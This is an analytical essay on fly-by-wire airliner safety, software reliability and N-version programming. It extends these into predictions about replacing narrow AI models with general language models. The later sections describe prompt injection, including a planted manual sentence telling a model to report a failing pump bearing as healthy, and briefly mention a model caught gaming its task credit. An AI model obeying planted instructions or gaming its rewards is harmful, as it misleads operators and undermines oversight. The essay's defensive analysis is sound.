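Fly-by-wire airliners use computers in place of the steel cables that connected the pilots' controls to the wings and tail. Because a crew cannot stop in mid-air to repair a computer, manufacturers needed backups that a software fault could not affect. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire to airliners with the A320 in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in 1995. Both companies built in several computers, simpler control modes that bypass most of the software, and a few mechanical controls.

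Fly-by-wire airliners now have the lowest accident rate of any generation of jets. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, happened on an older design to which Boeing had added one powerful automatic function without comparable protection.

### From cables to computers

On a conventional jet, cables run from the cockpit to valves near the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. The valves feed hydraulic fluid to pistons that move the panels. The cables, pulleys and brackets are heavy, and the cables stretch and need regular adjustment, as the Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley (2001) explains in *Boeing B-777*.

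In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the controls. Computers work out how far each control surface should move and send electrical commands to the pistons. Removing the cables saves weight. Because the computers react faster than an alert pilot, Boeing could make the 777's control surfaces smaller.

The computers can also keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In the A320's normal mode, a pilot cannot exceed the limit, however hard they pull. On the 777, the controls become much heavier near the limit, but a determined pilot can still exceed it. Airbus's design protects better than Boeing's against a pilot who panics, but less well against a computer that has the wrong data.

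### How the A320 and the 777 are arranged

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), and either type can control the aircraft's pitch. According to PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer*, the two types have different hardware and software. Each computer has two halves that run separately written programs. One half calculates the command and the other checks it, and the computer disconnects itself if they disagree by too much.

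As computers or sensors fail, the system drops from its normal mode to an alternate one with fewer protections, and then to a direct mode in which the panels follow the pilot's stick. If all five computers stop, the pilots can still use mechanical links to move the rudder with their pedals and the horizontal part of the tail with a wheel. That is enough to keep the aircraft in the air while they try to restore a computer.

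Boeing gave the 777 three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes that do the same calculations. A lane that disagrees with the other two drops out. The three computers then compare results and use the middle value. If they calculate 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the command is 2.1, whereas the average would be 4.4. The 777 can carry passengers for ten days with two lanes out of order, provided they are in different computers.

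Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalls in *Ada / Boeing 777*, a post to an online discussion group, that Boeing used three compilers to translate one source program for three types of processor. If so, the different processors protect against a fault in one type, but a mistake in the source program could affect all nine lanes, much as a bad program could affect all three processors in a Tricon.

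Boeing protects against such a mistake with equipment outside the primary computers. Four simpler, mainly analogue units pass commands to the pistons. In direct mode, they bypass the primary computers and take commands directly from the pilots' controls. Cables still operate two of the wing panels and a backup control for the tail.

The 777 also introduced shared cabinets that run many less critical programs, such as those for the cockpit displays. The operating system gives each program its own block of memory and a fixed slot in a repeating timetable, and the hardware prevents it from writing outside that block. With this separation, called partitioning, a program that freezes wastes only its own slot, and programs can't overwrite each other's data as the tasks in the Therac-25 could. The flight controls have separate data lines, which exchange information with the other systems through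 a gateway.

The fallback modes leave more of the work to the pilots, who may not be ready for it. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers switched to a mode without stall protection, the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the wing stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Switching to a simpler mode when data is bad is a safeguard only if pilots practice flying in that mode.

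### Accident rates by generation

Airbus divides jets into four generations. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives these ten-year average rates:

| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
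| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 2025 |

Much else improved between 1981 and 2025. In the 1980s, airlines began training crews to question each other's decisions, and they later set up formal systems for finding hazards before they caused accidents. Aircraft also gained instruments that warn of rising ground. The fairest comparison is between generations 3 and 4, because both rates cover the same ten years, but some of the difference may still come from the airlines and routes that use the newer jets.

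The best evidence for fly-by-wire is that the accidents it should prevent have become much rarer. Generation 4 jets use fly-by-wire to limit bank and angle of attack, which should prevent loss of control in flight. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, fatal accidents of this kind are 91% rarer on generation 4 jets than on generation 3, and generation 4 had none in the last decade. Runway accidents, which have more varied causes, fell by 60%.

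Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. It counts the 737 MAX as generation 3, which is reasonable because that aircraft still relies mostly on cables. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not determined the cause. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights that year, so one more accident would add less than 0.01 to the ten-year rate. The gap between the generations would remain if Airbus reversed either choice.

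### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask that a system failure that could destroy the aircraft happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. The target is not excessive, because an aircraft has many systems that could destroy it.

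If a system fails on average once per billion hours (114,000 years), the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours of testing is e<sup>−*T*/1,000,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *T* is three billion. To be 95% confident that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours, engineers would therefore have to run 1,000 copies day and night for 342 years without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years to produce one expected failure.

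Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other direction. Suppose a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion, so strong confidence in it has to come from evidence other than the test.

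Computers have become much faster since 1993. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could complete three billion hours in about four months. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that far more testing is now feasible. The result would still be in doubt, because it depends on whether the simulated flights include the rare events that matter and whether the program that checks the answers is right.

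Regulators instead accept evidence about how a company developed the software. The usual standard, DO-178, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Engineers must trace every line to a requirement and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. For a decision with ten on/off conditions, that takes as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination. The standard offers no way to convert this work into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage explaining that existing methods for predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

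Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators demand an extremely low failure rate and then accept weaker evidence because nobody can prove that a system meets it. A company's good record with the same methods is also less reassuring than it seems. If its last ten products all met the target and nothing else is known, their formula gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing it.

Airline flights have since provided some of the missing evidence. Generation 4 jets had made 293 million flights by the end of 2025, or roughly 600 million hours if a flight averages two hours. That is reassuring, but it is well short of three billion hours and covers many aircraft types and software versions.

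### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

If no single program can be shown to be good enough, one option is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority result. If the programs fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong at the same time.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

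The students' programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, in just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

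Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never copy each other or make the same mistake. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 runs. Two of them fail together once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

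Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that the experiment was a small classroom exercise without the discipline the method requires. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that none of the UCLA work had tested for independence. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs had tested for it and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

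A few hundred lines of student code cannot show how often professional avionics programs fail together, as Avizienis's side argued and Knight and Leveson had written much the same. But the people relying on independence had to justify it, and Butler and Finelli show that experiments cannot establish it. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and testers who assumed independence would calculate that the programs fail together about once in ten billion hours, a thousand times less often than they really do.

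The experiment also showed that voting helps. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate by a factor of several hundred. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues treat a second version as a way to reduce the risk that one development project turns out badly. That seems a better reason to pay for a second version than any calculated failure rate.

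The main objection to N-version programming has always been cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions. Lower cost doesn't make hard inputs easier to handle, so the experimenters will have to measure how often versions fail together, as Knight and Leveson did.

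The A320 places a weaker requirement on its separate programs than a voting system does. The two halves of each computer only have to disagree when one is wrong, because another computer can then take over. A bad command would go unnoticed only if both halves made nearly the same error at the same moment.

### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth dived twice without any command from the pilots, falling 650 feet the first time and 400 the second. The dives injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Many were hurt because they were not wearing seat belts.

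One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun to send bursts of false readings, including extreme angles of attack. If one reading jumped away from the others, the flight computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false reading was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted it. The computers accepted a false angle of attack this way and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

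All three primary computers followed that rule, so having three of them did not help. Australian investigators found that the air data fault had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of the units' operation. Simulator tests could have exposed the flaw only if someone had thought to include false readings 1.2 seconds apart.

After the second dive, the system switched to its alternate mode, which lacks the protections that had caused the dives. The crew landed safely at an airfield on the coast, and Airbus later rewrote the rule.

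### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 first flew in 1967, and the MAX version, which entered service in 2017, still moves its main control surfaces with cables and hydraulics. Its engines are larger and sit further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added a function called MCAS that tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like them and pilots would not need expensive new training.

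MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. A wrong reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight that crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

Regulations do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so they should have ruled out MCAS. But how strictly the rules apply depends on how severe the manufacturer judges a failure to be, and Boeing rated a false activation below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize it and respond within about four seconds. Its simulator tests did not include the other warnings a faulty sensor triggers, such as a shaking control column and airspeed alerts. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots'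 manual.

One independent protection worked, though not reliably. It was a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the motor that tilts the tail. The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew used the switches and landed safely. The next crew did not use them. The Ethiopian crew did, but then had to tilt the tail by hand with a wheel, and air pressure at high speed made the wheel almost impossible to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

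Boeing's corrected version, which required no new technology, compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people received minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The upset lasted four to five seconds, according to a notice from French investigators relayed on the System Safety Mailing List in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*. The autopilot apparently stayed on and corrected the flight path. The crew diverted to Tampa.

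Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one ELAC model running a particular software version. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software normally has to detect and discard the bad value. In the worst case, according to Airbus's message to operators in AirInsight, the elevators could move without a command. American investigators were more cautious in their preliminary report, reprinted in Adam Report (2026), and described the software's design as a possible contributing factor.

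A fault in one ELAC reached the elevators and made the nose drop before anything overruled it, even though the other computers ran different software. The fault was brief and the aircraft recovered, but a larger movement might have overloaded the airframe before the system could correct it.

On November 28, four weeks after the incident, European and American regulators ordered airlines to fix the aircraft before carrying passengers again. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* puts the number of aircraft at about 6,000. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, though some needed a different computer. By December 1, fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix, according to *Single event upset* by SIDC, a Belgian solar research center. The work went much faster than Abbott's pacemaker updates because airlines have mechanics at hand and regulators can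 ground unrepaired aircraft.

### What the backups cost

Airbus and Boeing had to satisfy a regulator before they could sell an aircraft, and the regulator started by asking what would happen when each part failed. Unlike the engineers who analyzed the Therac-25, the designers of the A320 and 777 assumed that the software would sometimes be wrong and gave pilots ways to fly without it. Airlines also have to report serious incidents, and public investigators publish their findings, so a fault on one aircraft can lead to repairs on thousands.

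This independence is expensive. Airbus pays for several programs and two kinds of computer to do work that one program on one computer could do, and Boeing installs nine processing lanes and an analogue route that bypasses them. Any change to critical software needs new evidence and approval, which delays good changes as well as bad ones. Pilots need training in modes that most of them will never use outside a simulator.

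The 737 MAX shows how strong the pressure to avoid such costs can be. Comparing two sensors already on the aircraft would have cost little, but a more elaborate system might have required more training, and Boeing had promised airlines they would not need it. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere, and the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

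## What the seven cases share, and what they predict for AI models

Airbus and Boeing kept simpler controls underneath their computers, while AECL kept very little underneath the Therac-25's program. The other manufacturers and owners fall in between.

| Case | What computers replaced | Main gain | Independent safety layer | How outsiders could get in | Shared part | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
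| Therac-25 | Hardwired interlocks | Less hardware to build | AECL left out most of it | No known route | One processor and memory, code from older models | Six overdoses, three deaths |
| Petro Rabigh refinery | Relay and solid-state shutdown logic | Event logs, self-testing, easy changes | A separate controller, which attackers reprogrammed | Office network, then an engineer's PC | One program on three processors | Two shutdowns, no injuries |
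| US water systems | Relay panels and staff visits | Remote monitoring | Hand switches, where utilities had kept them | Cellular modems open to the internet | Similar setups from the same contractors | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices |
| Cars | Mechanical linkages | Stability control, which saved over 7,000 American lives in five years | Hydraulic brakes, though a message could disable the Jeep's pedal | Cellular modem in the radio | One network for radio and brakes | No known crash from a malicious remote attack |
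| Pumps and pacemakers | Roller clamps, fixed-rate pacemakers | Dose alerts, new settings without surgery | Little outside the device's own software | Hospital networks, radio links | One firmware in many devices | Many injuries from ordinary faults, none confirmed from attacks |
| Office and hospital computers | Paper records | Quick access, one repair for every user | Paper copies, other hospitals | Missing Windows updates (the CrowdStrike crash needed no attacker) | Windows, one security program | About 19,500 cancelled appointments in England, 759 disrupted US hospitals |
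| Airliners | Control cables | Less weight, protection against stalls | Different computers, simpler modes, some mechanical controls | None in these accidents | One rule in all three main computers on Qantas Flight 72 | 119 injuries on that flight; 346 deaths on the 737 MAX, which lacked comparable protection |

### Programs, networks and missing backups

In many of these cases, an owner or manufacturer put a program in control, connected it to a network and gave up an old backup. The computer did not cause everything that followed, and a few comparisons separate the effects of the three changes.

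The two Therac machines give the best evidence about backups, because both had the same editing fault and no outsider attacked either of them. The fault killed people only on the Therac-25, which lacked the older machine's protective circuits.

Software caused harm even without a network or an attacker. One infusion pump registered a single key press as several, and on Qantas Flight 72 a rule for handling bad sensor data made a healthy aircraft dive. But stability control also depends on software, and it needs no outside connection.

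Networks created few of the weaknesses in these cases. Modbus and the CAN bus accepted messages without checking who sent them long before strangers could send any. Connecting them changed who could exploit that weakness and how many machines one person could reach. Somebody would have had to open a cabinet in each of thirty Minnesota towns to defeat a hardwired interlock in all of them. Isolation does not give complete protection, since Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB drive. A network can also deliver a repair to every machine at once.

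Losing an independent backup can cause more accidents than a much more reliable controller prevents. Suppose a plant's controller makes a dangerous error once in 100 years, and a separate shutdown device fails one time in 1,000. The plant then has an accident about once in 100,000 years. If a tenth of the controller's errors also disable the shutdown device, perhaps because the two share a program or a password, the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years. Even with a controller ten times as reliable, it would still have ten times as many accidents as it did with the original controller and an independent shutdown device.

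### Famous failures have no denominator

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. People seldom investigate a controller that works, so the cases are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. Triton is publicly known to have reached one refinery, but more than 2,000 Tricon systems were running by 2001. Accident reports also don't show how many machines lost a backup and then ran safely for decades. This problem affects the comparison between the two Therac machines less, because Frank Borger found the fault on a machine that had not hurt anyone.

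Computers have mostly had good safety results in industry-wide studies, as with fly-by-wire jets and stability control, though trials of smart pumps were inconclusive. None of these studies shows that computers increased harm overall, although a single product can be very dangerous, as the Therac-25 was.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because some failures never come to light. The Therac-20's fault nearly didn't.

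### Five predictions

If general AI models replace narrow ones in the same way, five things should follow. Each could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance improves | Compare errors on ordinary cases before and after the change | The narrow model stays ahead even after developers adapt the general one |
| Rare failures become harder to rule out | Compare the lowest failure rate that each model's tests can support | Equal testing supports an equally low rate for both |
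| New inputs become attack routes | List the inputs that outsiders can write to, and record where attacks arrive | Models reliably ignore instructions that attackers plant there |
| Products with a shared part fail together | Count how often two products fail on the same input or the same day | Their failures overlap no more than those of unrelated products |
| Harm depends most on the independent layer | Compare the results of similar errors with and without one | Better models reduce harm as much as separate safeguards do |

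Owners will see average performance improve and may decide that the old safeguard is a needless expense, just when rare failures and attacks are harder to rule out. AECL made roughly this mistake after the Therac-6 and Therac-20 had worked well for several years.

### What changes when a general model takes over

Suppose a plant uses a narrow model to monitor a pump. The model takes readings from three vibration sensors and produces one number, the chance that a bearing is failing. If the number exceeds 0.8, the control system stops the pump. The owner then replaces the narrow model with a general language model, which reads the same vibration data along with the maintenance log, the engineers' emails and the manufacturer's manual. The language model writes a recommendation, and a later version can operate the pump itself.

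The first change is a wider range of inputs. This can help a great deal, because the manual might explain that strong vibration is normal during startup. But the answer may now depend on how somebody phrased a note. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues gave a language model the same task about the same network, changing only the wording of the network's description. Accuracy varied by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A test using notes in one engineer's style is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will handle another's.

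The outputs also become open-ended. The narrow model can make two mistakes, stopping a good pump or letting a bad one run, and an engineer can prepare for both. The general model might also invent a maintenance record, recommend the wrong part or open the wrong valve. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that engineers can work out the hazards of a single-function system from its function and surroundings. The hazards of a general model depend on everything people might ask of it.

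*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the main danger is that it might press too hard on a frail person, so it needs a force limit. In a factory, maintenance workers are most at risk, and they need a way to disable it before they start work. One of the three researchers found it hard to analyze the safety of even an electric car motor before knowing which wheels it would drive.

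A developer can recover part of the analysis by building a product with one purpose. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, an app that gives medical advice does not need to answer questions about chemical weapons, and its developer can block them. But if somebody gets past the block, the general model underneath can still produce answers that a narrow model could not.

The biggest change for security is that data and instructions now arrive through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack that places instructions in the material a model processes so that the model follows them. If someone adds a sentence to the manufacturer's manual stating that vibration alarms on this pump are a known sensor fault and that the model should report the bearing as healthy, the general model may follow that instruction. A false vibration reading could cause the narrow model to misjudge the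 bearing, but no reading could instruct it to ignore the other two sensors.

Mario Fritz, a computer security researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, traces the problem to current general models' failure to separate data from instructions, a basic rule of computer security. In *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), he argues that it is unclear how to impose this separation. In 2023, Fritz and colleagues demonstrated an indirect version of the attack, in which the attacker plants text where the model will later read it and never talks to the model. The danger has grown because developers now let these models control other software, a role Fritz compares to that of an operating system.

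When the key switch on a Tricon controller is set to RUN, the controller accepts sensor readings but rejects new programs. A general model has no equivalent setting, because anything it reads could act as a new instruction. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, which will stop many attacks, but training does not create a barrier like the switch. Where methods exist that rule out a type of attack completely, Fritz prefers them to good benchmark scores.

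A product can also limit what a successful attack achieves. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging whole AI systems instead of single models, recommends separating the writing of text from the authority to act. A customer service assistant may draft an explanation of a refund, but a separate check decides whether to pay it. An attacker who controls the text can't collect the money unless the person or program making the check simply trusts the text.

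Many products depend on the same base model, so a trick that works on it may work on all of them, as the same attack worked on many towns' water controllers in July 2026. The problem is worse when one model checks another built on the same base. Suppose a plant's main model makes a serious mistake once in 100 decisions, and a second model misses one mistake in 100. If their failures are independent, a mistake gets through once in 10,000 decisions. If they share a base model and the checker misses half of the main model's mistakes, one gets through every 200 decisions. Engineers already have ways to analyze such shared failures, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using them to judge the strength of AI guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop harmful outputs.

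Users of the same model also share its supply chain. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warn in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that armed forces using commercial models take on their suppliers' weaknesses. Tampering with the training data or the finished model could affect military and civilian users at once. But a widely used model also has the advantages of any popular software.

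Finally, the supplier can change the model, so the system may behave differently even if the pump's owner has altered nothing. Abbas and colleagues list this among the ways a deployed system can go wrong. An update can silently change behavior that was already tested, and the old test results then no longer apply. Staying with the old version avoids this but means going without the supplier's repairs. The practical answer is to keep a large set of test cases from the plant and rerun them before every update, which the owner has to budget for several times a year.

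### What the early evidence shows

Wu, Hua and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested one of these predictions fairly directly in *OS-SPEAR*. They compared 22 AI agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to tap or type. Nine were general models with some training for this work, and 13 were specialised agents. In the safety tests, the agents faced distracting pop-ups, ordinary problems such as a lost network connection, and content that an attacker had planted to mislead them. They scored each agent by how often it took the correct action, minus how often it took the unsafe one.

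Only one general model ranked among the six safest, while five ranked among the seven least safe. When an attacker had planted content, general models took the unsafe action in an average of 10.0% of cases and specialised agents in 6.2%, based on the individual results. Wu and colleagues think general models understand more of what they read and are therefore more likely to follow instructions planted in it.

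The gap in ranking between general and specialised models almost disappears among the larger ones. The six largest models all ranked in the top ten, with the general ones 2nd, 7th, 8th and 10th and the specialised ones 4th and 9th. All five general models in the bottom group were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The large general models still followed planted content slightly more often than the large specialised ones.

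Wu and colleagues left out models such as GPT-5, which developers did not design for this kind of work, and much larger models may resist planted content better. The specialised agents are also not strictly narrow models, because their developers adapted them from general ones. The study is good evidence that training a small general model for one job makes it safer at that job, but weaker evidence about replacing an old single-purpose model with a leading general one.

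Rezaee's review makes the first prediction, about average performance, look less certain than the history of controllers would suggest. Rezaee distinguishes eight meanings of "replace", which people often treat as one. A general model may give the same answers as a specialised one without doing the same computation. It may match the accuracy but not the robustness. Or it may only choose and run a specialised model. These claims have very different implications for safety. In the last case the specialised model is still in use and its test results still apply, although the general model might call it at the wrong time or misreport its answer.

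Rezaee reviewed nine types of data and found that models working through language compete well with specialized models when there are only a few examples to learn from, or when a database already contains useful text. The review found no evidence that they generally replace specialized models. In one study it describes, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The simplified systems did as well or better, and they trained and ran up to a thousand times faster. Like the data in that study, vibration readings from a pump are a series of measurements over time, so the pump's owner might gain little from a language model that reads them directly.

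Several research fields also put specialised parts back after trying to do without them. Chemists, for example, reattached tools that process molecular structure when language models made errors with rings and branches. This evidence is limited, because one person selected the papers for the review and models have improved since many of the experiments. Still, engineers in the 1960s similarly kept analogue controllers on their most critical loops.

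### Where the analogy fails

A technician can test a small relay panel exhaustively, but nobody could ever do that with an AI model, narrow or general. A general model may even have fewer possible inputs than a narrow one. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel greyscale images a narrow model could receive has about 631,000 digits, while the number of possible 1,000-word texts a general model could receive, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, has about 4,700.

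Conventional software has another advantage over even narrow models, because engineers can inspect it more closely. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have examined a program closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, then 1,000 hours without failure make another 10,000 likely, far more than testing alone can support. Nobody can inspect a trained model closely enough to justify that prediction.

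Narrow models are still easier to test in one way, because their use is easy to describe. Statistical testing works only if the tests resemble what the system will meet in service. A tester can draw a random sample of a pump's readings from last year, but nobody has a list of everything people will write in next year's emails. General models are therefore harder to test, but the loss is smaller than the one plants accepted when they gave up relays.

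A second difference favors general models. A controller can't respond sensibly to a situation its programmer never considered, but a general model may cope because it has learned from a vast range of material. This is a strong argument, because a narrow model may give a confident score to something quite unlike its training data. The only evidence on this in *OS-SPEAR* gives the argument little support. When ordinary problems interrupted their work, general and specialised agents both chose the correct action in about 41% of cases. That result is not decisive, because this part of the test was small and the specialised agents also had a general model's broad training.

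More capable models may also be better at recognizing an attack. A faster PLC is no better than a slow one at detecting that a command came from an intruder, but larger models did better in the safety tests. If that continues, prompt injection could become rarer as models improve, and predictions based on industrial controllers would be too pessimistic. But attackers will also improve, and they need only one attack to succeed.

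Randomness makes the comparison less favorable. A PLC that starts from the same state with the same inputs gives the same output every time, but developers usually build some randomness into language models. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 100, a single test will miss the problem 99% of the time. A tester would have to ask the question about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, which makes tests repeatable but doesn't make the answers right.

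### Guards, better models and the advice to plants

On December 3, 2025, CISA and other security agencies, nine in all from seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which advises plant owners on using AI with equipment that controls physical processes. The agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there because of reliability problems, including the tendency to fabricate plausible but false information. They place small predictive models near the machinery, for example to spot unusual readings, and language models on the business network, where they can analyze data that the plant has sent out.

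Much of the advice would have helped in the earlier cases. The agencies want data to flow out of the plant without leaving a permanent way in. They also want conventional automation or manual control to take over if the AI fails, and they want people to keep the skills to run equipment by hand. They advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and to insist on being able to turn off AI features that come with new equipment.

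CISA and its partners also tell owners to compare false alarms with the number of real events, which matters as much for narrow models as for general ones. A model that checks the pump once a minute and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks will produce about 526 false alarms a year. If the pump has one real emergency a year, operators will probably have stopped paying attention to the alarms by the time it comes, as they did with the key alarms at Petro Rabigh.

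The guidance is voluntary, and models have improved a great deal in the year since. Better models weaken the point about fabrication more than the point about safety decisions, because a plant needs evidence that dangerous errors are very rare, and a higher average score does not provide it. The agencies also rely heavily on human approval. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so a tired operator's approval is a much weaker safeguard than a pressure switch.

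Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent their careers on computer safety, want guards that use no AI. For example, a drone can have an AI pilot and a conventional navigation system that takes over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace. Like the single-pulse circuit on the repaired Therac-25, this guard can act without identifying what went wrong. When a model writes a plan or a computer program, a conventional tool can check the result before anyone uses it.

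Simple guards tend to be crude, and an emergency stop is expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby take a solution from nuclear power, where a limitation system often corrects a problem before the final shutdown system has to act. A second AI model could serve as the limitation system. If the main model causes 100 dangerous situations a year and the second model corrects 90, the shutdown device acts 10 times instead of 100. The two models can share many errors without making the plant unsafe, because its safety depends on the shutdown device. The second model only has to make shutdowns less frequent.

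Khlaaf and Myers West are more skeptical of general models. They argue that training a model for general tasks adds ways to fail that its users must prepare for, and that no test of general ability can show that it is fit for a particular critical job. They note that regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. They also reject average human performance as a safety target, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That goes a little far, since patients and passengers care whether the new system hurts fewer people than the old one. But an average can hide a new kind of accident that no human would have caused.

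Developers of general models put more of their effort into the model itself, through careful training, testing designed to provoke bad behavior, and built-in guardrails. Some evidence supports this approach. The larger models in *OS-SPEAR* were safer, and an improvement to a base model can reach every product that uses it. McDermid and colleagues note that models which write out their reasoning give evaluators something to inspect. OpenAI's evaluators read a model's reasoning and caught it finding unintended ways to get credit for its tasks. Unlike a relay panel, a narrow image model needs such an explanation but usually can't provide one.

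The best argument for improving the model is that some jobs have no simple guard. A switch can measure the pressure in a pipe without AI, so in most plants an independent guard is cheap and there is little excuse for leaving it out. But a switch can't detect a pedestrian or a tumor, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for such a task often has to use AI to perceive the world. Engineers can then give only weak assurance that the guard will work.

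## Driving: from separate perception networks to one general model

A driverless car has to recognize pedestrians, which a pressure switch cannot do. Developers first used separate models for each task, but they increasingly use one large model that turns camera images into a planned path. The best crash data, from the robotaxi company Waymo, strongly favor driverless cars, but they cannot show how much the switch to one model contributed. Researchers have also used printed signs to control the behavior of models that can read text, though not yet in a car on the road.

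### Readable lists and learned numbers

In older, modular systems, one network finds objects in the images, another follows them from frame to frame, and a third predicts where they will go. Planning software, much of it written by hand, then chooses a path. Each stage passes the next a readable list, with entries such as "pedestrian 22 meters ahead, walking left at 1.4 meters per second." If the car does something wrong, an engineer can compare the lists with the video and find the stage that failed.

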